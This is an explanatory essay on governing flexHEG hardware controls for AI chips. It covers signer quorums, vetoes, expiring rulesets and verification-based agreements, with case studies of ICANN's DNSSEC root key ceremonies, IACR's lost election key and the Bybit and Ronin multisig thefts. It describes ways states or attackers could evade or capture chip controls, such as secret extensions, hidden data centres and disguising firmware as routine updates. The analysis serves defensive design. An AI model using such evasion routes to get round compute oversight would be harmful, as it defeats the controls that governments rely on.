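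#### Asking the chips

Another remedy is to require attestation from every chip, backed by rollback protection. But a state could falsely claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and could not report, while running them under a secret extension in a hidden data centre.

If the chips also needed individual licences, the state could offer to stop licensing the missing ones. The others would want proof that it had stopped, which is hard to give. A signature is itself evidence that somebody signed a message, but Petrie and Aarne think that showing nobody signed one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key.

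#### Preventing double signing

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in its own guarantee processor. This processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and would never sign two conflicting updates or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

This remedy has two problems. An approver needs a spare copy of its key in case the signing device breaks, but two devices that count separately could each sign a different version. The state would also keep the signing device on its own premises, and if it had learned how to defeat the guarantee processors on its AI chips, it might well defeat the signing device too, so the remedy is weakest against the state that Aarne and Petrie worry about most.

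### Limiting what later rules can do

Other remedies limit what the signers can impose without changing the signature requirements. A baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights", would always permit some kinds of computing, whatever the signers did or failed to do.

The baseline could allow anything on a small enough group of chips. In the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues, the chips would confirm to one another which chips were in the group and check that their combined speed was below a limit. They would then exchange very little data with anything outside it, so that an owner could not usefully join many small groups into a large one. The baseline could also permit particular jobs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running an AI model with its safeguards in place. But a state that could approve its own jobs could undermine the joint rules,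 and nobody could withdraw an approval if the model later proved dangerous.

A generous baseline would weaken a veto considerably. Aarne and Petrie think it might even make extensions unnecessary, since it would no longer be a disaster for most users if the rules expired. States might also accept majority voting more readily if they could fall back on the baseline when outvoted. But the major powers would probably still refuse any arrangement that could shut them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

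The baseline is hard to set because permitting too much leaves the authority little control, while permitting too little leaves owners little protection. It also has to be right the first time. The approvers cannot force owners to install a new baseline, since a right they could revoke would protect no one. Petrie and Aarne see this restriction as a major drawback, because an owner who found a security hole in the baseline could exploit it by letting the current rules expire.

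Dalrymple originally wanted to go further and have the ruleset restrict later rulesets. The approvers could then never add, for example, a requirement that chips report to the authorities. To check such a restriction, the device would need a formal language for writing rules, and a precise definition in that language of a "backdoor" or "phoning home". The language would have to be broad enough for rules that no one has thought of yet, but simple enough for experts to work out what a rule would do. The device would also need an error-free bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judge this infeasible for at least the early versions. They add that people with the power to make rules may not want to limit that power.

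Fairness is even harder to define than a back door. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a technical test for whether a future rule would disadvantage a particular state.

A ratchet is a simpler restriction that only lets rules become looser. It needs no formal language. The devices have no expiry date, and owners install an update only if they like what it permits. This removes the hostage problem, because no chip needs a fresh signature to keep running. But it gives little protection against capture, because owners would have good reason to install an update that removed every limit, even if thieves had signed it.

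A ratchet also has to start with strict rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI accident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure of its extent. New chips might then block all computations above a moderate size except those on an approved list, which would grow over time. The first of these chips could go to data centres that only run approved models, and research could move to the new chips later.

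Since nobody could force updates, the approvers would have to make them attractive. Newer chips could, for example, withhold advanced models from any device that could not prove it had the later firmware. But if better methods made smaller computations dangerous, the approvers could not impose a lower size limit, or force owners to repair a fault in the original rules.

### Ten-minute updates and changes of membership

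In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) asked for much faster changes than the three-month lifetimes imply. He wanted an authority that could update policies about every ten minutes, so that it could respond to an AI catastrophe as it unfolded. The chips could receive new policies by broadcast through a data diode, without sending anything back.

A ten-minute interval is almost 13,000 times shorter than a 90-day one, and this changes the requirements for the signing authority. An owner who expected an unwelcome policy could disconnect the receiver, so to make an emergency policy binding, the designers would have to make chips stop, or at least slow down, soon after they lost the broadcasts. A brief network fault could then halt an entire data centre. The approvers would also have to be reachable almost all the time, so the 23% in the table would become a serious problem for a 5-of-5 quorum.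 Several governments could hardly negotiate a ruleset in ten minutes, so they would probably have to agree on emergency policies in advance or let computers sign for them.

Dalrymple also wanted to rule out secret shutdowns. The authority could limit what chips may do only through policies it disclosed, though some of the tests in those policies could stay confidential. Full disclosure would also make secret extensions harder, if chips accepted only policies that all the approvers could see.

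His other request was for "a quorum to change the quorum", which would let one country or a few allies start the system and other states join later without anyone having to make new chips. The signing code allows this, since an update can rewrite the list of signers. But if three of five signatures can change the list, an attacker who holds three keys for a day can remove the other two approvers and keep control permanently. Three honest approvers who had fallen out with the other two could do the same.

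Unanimity prevents such a takeover but makes a lost key very hard to replace. If one of five approvers loses every copy of its key, the other four can extend the old rules indefinitely but cannot change them, even to give the fifth a new key. Requiring fewer signatures to replace a key would solve this, but it would also let that number of approvers replace a member who still had its key. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen keys, deleted keys, faulty updates and changes in who may vote among the questions that still needed research.

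### The case for a veto, and the case for no enforcement

Aarne and Petrie also give an argument for keeping the veto. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, it may be right that development should continue only while all the major powers consent. A state that stopped the chips would then be withdrawing its consent, which the system is supposed to allow. They think the veto would be most workable if designers could separate chips for research from chips that run finished models, particularly in critical services. The veto would cover the research chips, and the others would run under a baseline ruleset that did not permit research. However, this separation would not make the veto any safer if the state using it had secretly freed its own research chips from the controls.

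That possibility is a large part of why Aarne and Petrie suspect that an agreement without enforcement might last longer. Under a verification-based agreement, chips would prove what work they had done but would not block any of it. A state that saw another breaking the agreement could immediately stop complying.

They compare the two kinds of agreement with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. Winning an AI race is worth U, while losing it, or suffering a catastrophe, is worth 0. If d is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first power to break the agreement would win the race, neither gains by breaking it as long as:

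U × (1 − d) × p < 1

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U at 1.5 and d at 10%. They base the 10% loosely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The agreement then holds if p is below about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 0.56. Under their inequality, no head start makes cheating worthwhile once d exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one-third when U is 1.5. (The report prints this bound as 1/U, which is correct only when U is 2.)

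The kind of agreement mainly affects p. With verification alone, the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating, so p stays near 0.5, and breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68. With enforced rules, the victim's chips stay restricted until the victim finds a way to free them, and the cheat can veto any loosening of the rules. If that raises p to 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.2, which is more than keeping it is worth.

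The result depends a good deal on the assumption that losing the race is no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that cheating could be more tempting than the model suggests. If losing the race were worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the limit on p in their main example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.61. Verification would still pass at p = 0.5, but with much less room for slow detection.

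Another weakness of verification is that it relies on the fear of retaliation, which may not deter a terrorist group. It also leaves every state with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the collapse of an agreement could set off a sudden race. Enforced rules would be more stable if a breach of a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, though in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such an advantage particularly plausible.

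As a compromise, an owner could lock its own chips to certain rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early, and prove to others that it had done so. If each owner promised to renew well before its commitment ran out, a missed renewal would give the others some warning.

Petrie and colleagues think verification, perhaps with such commitments and without forced updates, is probably the best way to keep to the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea. Someone would still have to sign the guarantee processor's firmware, and an attacker who gained the ability to sign it could make chips send false reports. But the chips would keep working if the signers quarrelled or lost their keys.

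## A shared key that has lasted: the root of the domain name system

Nobody has yet run a signing authority for AI chips, but one for the internet's names has worked since July 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a file that lists the servers for each top-level domain, such as .org or .nl. Those servers point to the servers for individual names. Computers called resolvers, many of them run by internet providers and companies, follow this chain to look up names for their users.

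DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the DNS, lets resolvers detect forged answers by checking signatures. Each level of the hierarchy authenticates the keys of the level below. No level above the root can authenticate its key, so a resolver needs the root's public key in its own settings from the start. *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* (Davies, 2020) explains that this makes the root key much harder to replace than the others. Kim Davies heads IANA, the arm of the non-profit corporation ICANN that manages the root.

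The root has two keys, held by separate organisations (Davies, 2020, *some simple/silly questions about root KSK ceremonies*). The American company Verisign uses a zone signing key to sign the contents of the root zone. ICANN uses the key signing key, called the root key below, only to sign the short list of keys that resolvers should accept for the root, including Verisign's. Someone who stole the root key could sign a zone signing key of their own and use it to forge the entire root zone. They would still have to get the forged answers to resolvers, for example by controlling part of the network.

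### A signing ceremony

ICANN uses the root key about four times a year, at events it calls key signing ceremonies. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys it needs signed for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Copies of the private root key are in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A module destroys its contents if anyone tries to open it. To use one, the participants have to get past several barriers, which Davies describes:

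| Barrier | Who can open it |
|---|---|
| Ceremony room | An access manager, who is not on site |
| Safe room inside it | The ceremony administrator and an internal witness, together |
| Safe with the modules | A designated safe controller |
| Deposit boxes with smart cards, in a second safe | The community representatives, each with a key to one box |
| The module itself | Any three of the site's seven smart cards |

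The trusted community representatives are outside volunteers, mostly internet engineers. Each site has its own seven, and a ceremony needs at least three of them. The cards stay in the building between ceremonies, and the representatives take home only the keys to their boxes.

The administrator then follows a published script, and the module signs Verisign's keys. Anyone present can object during the process. ICANN streams the event and publishes the recordings, software and logs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, for example, includes the planned script, a copy annotated on the day and the audit cameras' footage. That ceremony was scheduled for four and a half hours.

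Viewers can check that the participants followed the script and signed the published files, but not whether someone opened a safe a month earlier. To guard against that, ICANN relies on seismic and motion sensors, tamper-evident packaging and outside auditors. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key it knows was stolen.

ICANN relies on seven other representatives to guard against loss of the root key, while the others guard against its misuse. These seven hold recovery shares, which are pieces of the storage master key that protects the root key's backups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) lists the storage master key among its critical keys. The shares are for a disaster in which the working copies of the root key are lost, one of several emergencies covered by IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster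 Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025). Ordinary signatures do not require them.

### Signing ahead

A ceremony produces signatures for a quarter that has not yet begun. The fortieth ceremony, planned for 12 February 2020, was to produce those for April to June, so ICANN had 49 days to fix any problem before the signatures were needed.

On 11 February, a safe would not open during work to fit a newer lock. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. At first nobody was sure whether the lock had failed or the safe controller had made a mistake. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the lock's defences against burglars made the work harder. Davies worried that the representatives would have to fly home before the safe was open, leaving the ceremony without a quorum. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* dates the ceremony to 16 February,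 four days later than planned. Users would not have noticed the delay, because the signatures already in use were valid until the end of March.

The pandemic was a more serious threat. If each of a site's seven representatives independently had a 5% chance of missing a ceremony, five would be absent, and the quorum blocked, about once in 166,000 ceremonies. In the spring of 2020, travel restrictions threatened to keep most of them away at the same time. The ICANN board approved four options, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020):

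- Hold the April ceremony in Culpeper as planned.
- Use only the three Culpeper representatives who lived in the United States, with no margin if one fell ill.
- Use staff near Los Angeles, without the required representatives in the room.
- Stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators everywhere to switch off DNSSEC checks.

Without a ceremony or a successful switch-off, DNSSEC checks would have begun to fail in July, and resolvers that made them would have stopped finding names. ICANN chose the third option. Four representatives took part remotely and gave their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as their surrogates, as Kühne reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. On 23 April the staff signed keys for nine months instead of three. In February 2021, seven local staff met and signed for another nine months, so the two ceremonies covered a year and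 a half.

Signing this far ahead reduces security. A DNSSEC signature has a start date and an end date, so a thief could not have used the signatures for January to March 2021 in May 2020. But signing early committed ICANN to particular zone signing keys up to eleven months in advance. Verisign must have generated those keys by April, and then had to guard some of them for about eight months before using them. If someone had stolen one in the meantime, ICANN would already have signed it with the root key.

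ICANN could still have destroyed that signature and held a new ceremony, provided nobody else had a copy. After publication, resolvers would have accepted the stolen key until the signature expired, unless ICANN replaced the root key.

ICANN therefore kept the later signatures and released them on the usual schedule. Pavez (2020), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced the handover of the last set to Verisign on 16 November. Releasing the signatures in stages shortened the period in which they could leak from Verisign, but it also meant that ICANN alone decided on the later releases, each of which would normally have followed its own ceremony. ICANN could not alter the signatures, but it could have withheld them.

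Holding ceremonies less often also left the equipment unattended for longer. IANA's list suggests that Culpeper held no signing ceremony between November 2019 and October 2021, a gap of 23 months. Davies argues against adding more sites for this reason, since each would sit unused for longer and offer more opportunity for secret tampering.

A chip authority could copy the 2020 arrangement with Petrie's firmware licences by signing them in advance and having a custodian release them gradually. This would not work with his later security blocks, because their random challenges make it impossible to sign in advance.

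### Replacing a key that is already everywhere

ICANN can generate a new root key at any ceremony, but a resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures will accept signatures made with the new key only if the new public key is in its settings. Nobody has a full list of these resolvers or the power to update them all.

Some operators install the new key by hand, and others receive it with a software update. Many resolvers can also add it automatically. ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone, in a list signed with the old key, and the resolver adds the new key to its settings if it is still listed after at least 30 days. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) quotes this rule from the RFC 5011 standard. The delay gives ICANN time to react if a thief with the old key tries to introduce a key of his own.

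A similar delay could protect flexHEG against an attacker who briefly held enough approvers' keys to remove the other approvers from the list of signers. If chips waited 30 days before accepting a new list, the other approvers would have time to object, though the chips would need a way to receive and recognise the objection.

ICANN planned the first change of root key for 11 October 2017 but called it off about two weeks before. Some resolvers had recently begun reporting to the root servers which root keys they trusted, and too many of the reports listed only the old key. Wessels and Arends write in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that these reports were noisy. A report can pass through other machines, so it may not come from the address of the resolver that made it. It also doesn't show how many people, if any, use that resolver. ICANN therefore couldn't tell whether the problem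 would affect a few test machines or millions of users.

The change went ahead exactly a year later and caused little disruption. Verisign's article *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (CircleID, 2019) gives much of the credit to outreach by ICANN and Verisign. That is possible, but the 2017 reports may also have exaggerated the danger, and the smooth result doesn't show which explanation is right.

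#### The change of October 2026

APNIC notes that a root key was meant to serve for about five years. The first two each signed for eight. ICANN generated a replacement in April 2023 but never used it, because a move to new security modules required a different key. It generated that key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and added it to the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before the planned change. Resolvers that follow the automatic procedure could trust it from 10 February 2025.

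The long wait also gave ICANN a spare key. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) mentions the possibility of changing to the new key earlier if necessary. In 2020 Davies had raised the idea of a standby key stored separately, so that the same disaster could not destroy or expose both keys. KSK-2024 lacks that protection because ICANN keeps it at the same two sites as the old key.

Three months before the change, ICANN said that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key, much as in 2018. This figure leaves out resolvers that don't report, which probably include many with old software. It also counts machines rather than users, so nobody could tell from it how many people would lose service.

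ICANN began signing with the new key at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. On 15 October it announced that the change had gone as planned and it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a summary by JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The summary does not include the number of affected systems.

*Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, adds detail on the first two days. The newsletter's own query confirmed the new signature, and the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare validated the answers. It also found two complaints in user forums. One administrator wrote that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed names, so messages were piling up. A user of an Asus router found that its firmware contained only the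 old key. Two forum posts are too few to estimate how many systems failed, but they show that these devices stopped finding names because their software was out of date.

ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it at a ceremony in April. A resolver that had been in storage since before 2025 would then have no working key, and its owner would have to install one. A chip with a replaceable key would have the same problem after long storage.

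### Who chooses the representatives

ICANN chooses the trusted community representatives. ICANN (2010) invited volunteers to submit statements of interest and said it would select 21. People with ties to ICANN, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce were not eligible, according to *Trusted Community Representatives* (2010), a repost of the announcement. The first group came from countries including Benin, Brazil, China, Nepal, Russia and Sweden (IANA, *Launch TCR Selection*, 2010). Several served for 14 years or more. They don't represent their governments, and no electorate can remove them.

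A representative can object during a ceremony, decline to vouch for it afterwards or stay away. Five of the seven would have to stay away to block a ceremony at one site, and ten of the fourteen to block both. Even that would not be a real veto, because the smart cards are in ICANN's own safes and ICANN has drilled open the deposit boxes of two representatives who had resigned. Its disaster plans also allow staff to hold a ceremony without any representatives.

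In March 2020 this led to an argument on a mailing list for DNS operators. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) quotes Sergey Myasoedov's warning that using the credentials without the representatives present "will shatter confidence in TCR model". Davies replied that he hoped confidence did not depend on the representatives alone, since ICANN also published its recordings and submitted to outside audits. IANA (2026) has since reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions.

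ICANN writes the rules that its auditors check it against. An internal committee approved the emergency changes on 6 April 2020. Staff consulted the representatives, the auditor and Verisign, but no formal public consultation was required. ICANN's power to change its own rules probably kept the system running, because a strict rule that three representatives must be in the room could have halted it. It also means that the quorum protects against a dishonest employee much better than against a decision by ICANN itself. In flexHEG, each approver would keep its own private key, so nobody could get round a refusal by drilling open a box.

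The representatives also have no say over what the root zone contains. They witness the signing of Verisign's keys, and Verisign then uses those keys to sign changes to the zone without another ceremony. A representative who objected to removing a country's domain could not stop it by refusing to sign the change.

The US Department of Commerce supervised this work until its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. In 2010 ICANN said it managed the root key "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). The department also had to approve each change to the root zone. Since the contract ended, an ICANN affiliate called PTI has managed the root zone under a contract from ICANN, using ICANN's property and staff, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020).

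This removed one government's formal authority over the root, but the equipment stayed where it was. Both sites are in the United States, ICANN and Verisign are American organisations, and all of them are subject to US courts. When ICANN feared losing access to its sites in 2020, it discussed special guidance with the US government. Davies has asked whether there should be sites elsewhere, but they would be expensive and give attackers more places to attack. The cards belong to people from many countries, yet a single government could seize every module and card at the two sites.

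### Names and chips

Ceremonies like ICANN's would suit flexHEG rulesets better than individual chip licences. With a new ruleset every three months, about as often as ICANN holds a ceremony, the approvers could sign each one in public from a published script. Computers would have to sign the licences automatically, so observers could watch only the approval of the list of chips that receive them.

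The root key's signers have also had an easier political task than a chip authority would. At most ceremonies they approve a routine set of keys that nearly everyone wants approved. Refusing would harm all DNSSEC users at once, so it would offer little advantage in a dispute with one company or country. A chip authority would have to decide who may compute and how much, and its members could gain a good deal by refusing permission.

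Resolver operators generally want the new key, because their customers lose service without it. A data centre about to face stricter rules has an incentive to avoid the new key. ICANN could give operators almost two years to update and rely on most of them to cooperate, but a chip authority that waited that long would let anyone who wanted to evade the new rules keep operating under the old ones.

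An operator can also get around a DNSSEC failure by switching off the resolver's checks. The resolver still works, because the root key authenticates names and does not license machines to run, but it will accept forged answers. The board's last resort in 2020 depended on this option. The owner of a chip that fails closed would not have it.

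## Two quorums that failed: the IACR election and the Bybit theft

ICANN's quorum has so far produced its signatures in time, even during the pandemic, but two other quorums failed in 2025. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to repeat an election because one of its three key holders had lost his key. Earlier that year, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion because its key holders approved a message that differed from the one on their screens.

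### One missing share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in 2025 for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts each vote in the voter's browser. Voting lasted from 17 October to 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

IACR had an election committee of three, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, who also acted as trustees of the decryption key. Each trustee generated a public and a private key, as heise online's *WTF* explains. Helios combines the three public keys into one, which the voters' browsers use to encrypt the ballots. The matching private key is the sum of three very large secret numbers, one for each trustee:

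x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Nobody ever computes x. When voting closes, Helios adds up the encrypted votes without decrypting them. Each trustee then applies his own number to the encrypted totals, and the three results, called decryption shares, together reveal the count. If x₃ is missing, x₁ and x₂ don't help to find x, because x₃ could be anything. A sum has no redundancy, unlike a 2-of-3 split, where any two points determine the line.

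Two trustees uploaded their shares, but Yung had lost his private key and could not, so IACR cancelled the election. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the core of IACR's statement, in which the association blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and described the result as "technically impossible" to obtain or verify.

The trustees made the key in such a way that no machine ever held all of it. Nobody could have stolen it from one place, but there was also no master copy to restore it from. Only Yung could have backed up his share. According to a reader's comment under *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the *New York Times* that managing secret keys was the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

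The association had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to work out the result or read individual votes. This made collusion difficult but an accident fairly likely. For example, if each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing his key during an election, a 3-of-3 quorum fails in about 3% of elections and a 2-of-3 quorum in about 0.03%.

IACR chose a 2-of-3 quorum for the rerun, which it scheduled for 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll. It also promised clearer written procedures for the trustees. Turner reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

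The new threshold let two trustees decrypt votes without the third, which the original had prevented. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed this out, and another suggested 3 of 5. Even 3 of 4 would have prevented any two trustees from decrypting votes on their own while allowing for one lost key. The association's rules may have made it awkward to add trustees, because the trustees were the members of a three-person committee. IACR lists Abdalla as the sitting president, and his term was among those about to end. Nothing suggests that he misused his share, but a trustee with no office in the association would have been more clearly independent.

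A lost key delayed IACR's election by about a month. IACR could rerun the vote because the key was for that election only and the members could vote again. A chip authority could not start again like this if its chips accepted only a fixed list of signers. The unanimous rule that Aarne and Petrie propose for new flexHEG rulesets has the same weakness as IACR's original arrangement, but a state could protect itself against losing its key, without giving up its veto, by dividing the key among three of its own offices, any two of which could sign. If there were five approvers and all did this, and each key or share had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one approver could not sign would fall from about 4.9% to about 0.15%. Each state would then have three places to guard instead of one, but a thief would need to break into two of them.

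### A routine transfer

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. It kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, an account whose signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on that network that carried out a transaction only if at least three authorised people signed it. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* puts the number of signers at six. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and signed them with separate hardware devices.

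On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what they thought was a routine transfer to a hot wallet, an account the exchange keeps online for daily business. Bybit (2025) announced that day that an attacker had "masked the signing interface" and taken more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion.

In an interim forensic report, the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to a developer's machine at Safe and said it had found no evidence of a break-in at Bybit, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published within hours of the theft, had suggested that the attackers compromised several signers' devices.

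The developer had been tricked earlier that month, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The Daily Hodl (2025) quotes Safe's explanation that he was one of very few staff with a high level of access. The attackers stole temporary credentials that let them bypass the company's multi-factor login, and changed the code of its web page. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that public web archives hold copies of that code from 19 February both with and without the change, so the altered page was online two days before the theft. The attackers removed their code two minutes after the theft.

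The page worked normally for Safe's other customers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the added code acted only when one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet. The code then sent a different message to the signing device while the page still showed the transfer the signer expected. Three people signed, and all three signatures were valid.

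The message they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet, rather than ordering a payment. The new program belonged to the attackers, who could then empty the wallet without any further signature from Bybit. The equivalent for an AI chip would be new firmware disguised as a routine licence. Bybit's wallet was vulnerable because the same three signatures could authorise either a payment or a change to the wallet's program. If program changes had required different keys, signatures made for a payment could not have authorised the replacement.

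The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers whom the bureau calls TraderTraitor. The notice gives no evidence for the attribution, but Rivas and colleagues say the investigator ZachXBT reached a similar conclusion by following the stolen money.

### What the signing devices showed

A hardware signing device has its own screen, which is supposed to protect its owner if the computer is compromised. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last of the three signers, said he had checked the web address and the destination on Safe's page. According to Cyfrin, he admitted that he "didn't check fully" what his device displayed. About half an hour after signing, he received an emergency call.

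A fuller check might not have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how the two messages would have looked on common wallets. Some devices cannot decode such a message, so their owners have to "blind-sign" it. Others show its parts, including a code for the type of operation that differed from the code for an ordinary transfer. But most of the message was a long string of characters that no person could read. Bybit had also approved a genuine transaction with the same operation code on 14 January, so even a signer who noticed the code might have had an innocent explanation for it.

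Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (June 2025) blamed the theft on a compromised outside service and stressed that Bybit's own infrastructure was intact. That fits the forensic findings, but Bybit had chosen a wallet whose messages its signers could not easily read, and had left them relying on the supplier's page to interpret those messages.

Bybit's AI system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals also failed to stop the attack, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Safe's server apparently accepted signatures that did not match the transaction it had on file. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it has since begun to reject such mismatches. They think an internal service at Bybit that compared every transaction with a fixed policy might also have prevented the theft.

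### Counting keys and counting holders

Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if someone can deceive the signers. More signers would have helped very little, because they would all have read the same page. Suppose that each signer independently has a 5% chance, p, of approving a false message, and that there is a 1% chance, c, that someone has corrupted the shared page well enough to fool everybody. If k people must sign, the chance that a false message passes is:

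c + (1 − c) × pᵏ

The chance that all signers approve is about 1.01% with three signers and about 1.00% with five. If each of three signers instead has a separate display with an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that all three approve falls to about 0.02%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a chip authority should buy its approvers different displays before it adds more approvers.

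A quorum can also fail through a single break-in if one organisation controls enough of the keys, as happened at the Ronin bridge, which moved money between Ethereum and the network of the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine computers, called validators. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, said after the theft that it ran four of them. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a community organisation, which had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Thieves who broke into Sky Mavis in March 2022 could therefore produce all five signatures, and they took $625 million, according to Cryptonews' *The Bybit Hack Explained*.

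Rival governments are unlikely to give one another their keys, but they might buy signing devices from the same manufacturer or rely on the same contractor to maintain them. Smaller states that share a collective signature might leave the work to whichever member has the most engineers. An audit of a quorum therefore has to establish who can use each key, including anyone with remote access or a temporary permission. Emergency arrangements like ICANN's surrogates in 2020 need particular care, because people tend to forget them when the emergency is over. Automatic expiry would have removed the leftover permission at Ronin.

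### What a state's representative could check

A representative of one flexHEG approver who receives a new version of the guarantee processor's firmware would have to decide whether to sign it. The file would be machine code, which few people can read. The simplest check is whether everyone has the same file. The representative can calculate its hash on a separate computer and compare it with the hashes the other approvers obtained, then with the one on the signing device's own screen. A common kind of hash has 64 characters, so two people can read it to each other over the telephone. These comparisons would expose a substituted file, the trick used against Bybit, but would not show what the file does.

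The representative's engineers need the source code for that, the version that programmers write and can read. They can compare it with the previous version and examine every change. They can also turn it into machine code on their own computers and check that the result is identical to the file they have been asked to sign, a method known as reproducible builds. If it is identical, nobody has added anything while turning the source code into the finished file. Rebuilding cannot detect a harmful instruction already in the source code, so someone still has to read the source code.

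The manufacturer has to cooperate with this. FlexHEG's open-source design would make it possible, but Nvidia might refuse to give several governments its source code. A representative who could see only the finished file would have to trust the manufacturer about what the file contains. Five such representatives would depend on the manufacturer much as Bybit's three signers depended on Safe.

The representative's engineers could also install the firmware on a few chips and run them for some weeks. This would probably reveal a fault that makes many chips crash, but it would be much less reliable at detecting sabotage, since the code on Safe's page worked normally for everyone except its target. Harmful firmware could likewise check a chip's identity number and activate only on a particular owner's chips. Testing chips taken at random from the state's own data centres would help, though not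 if the code stayed inactive until a later date.

Licences and simple rules are easier to check. The three numbers in one of Petrie's firmware licences would fit on a small screen, and a cap on the number of connected chips is a single figure. But a ruleset in a general programming language could be as hard to understand as firmware. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed only a few kinds of transfer and could have used a simpler wallet with readable messages. A chip authority could similarly limit rulesets to a few adjustable values. This would remove some of the flexibility that gives flexHEG its name, and an unforeseen danger might then require new firmware.

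States also differ in how many chip engineers they have. If four of five approvers rely on the fifth's assessment of the source code, all five approvals depend on that one assessment. An approver could hire outside experts, as long as the others did not hire the same ones.

### Refusing, and having time to refuse

The remedies would have made different contributions in the three cases:

| Remedy | IACR election | Bybit | Ronin |
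|---|---|---|---|
| Spare holders | Would have saved the result | No help | No help |
| A separate, readable display for each signer | No help | Would probably have exposed the false message | No help |
| Independent rebuilding of the software | No help | Might have avoided the altered page | No help |
| Separate control of each key | Already in place | Apparently in place | Would have made the theft much harder |
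| A delay before the action takes effect | No help | Might have given time to cancel | Might have given time to cancel |

For Bybit, independent rebuilding would have meant running its own copy of Safe's page, built from reviewed source code. That copy would not have contained the code the attackers added.

A representative who has doubts about an update also needs to be able to refuse it. If the current firmware expires on Friday and the new version arrives on Wednesday, refusing to sign would stop every chip, so the representative would be under strong pressure to sign first and examine the file later. The extensions in Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration would relieve this pressure, because the chips could keep running the current version while the representative's engineers finish examining the new one.

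But extensions would be so routine that an attacker might disguise a new ruleset as one, much as Bybit's attackers disguised a new program as a payment. The approvers could guard against this by using one key for extensions and another for new rulesets. Chips would then reject any new ruleset signed with the extension key, even if the approver's screen had shown an extension.

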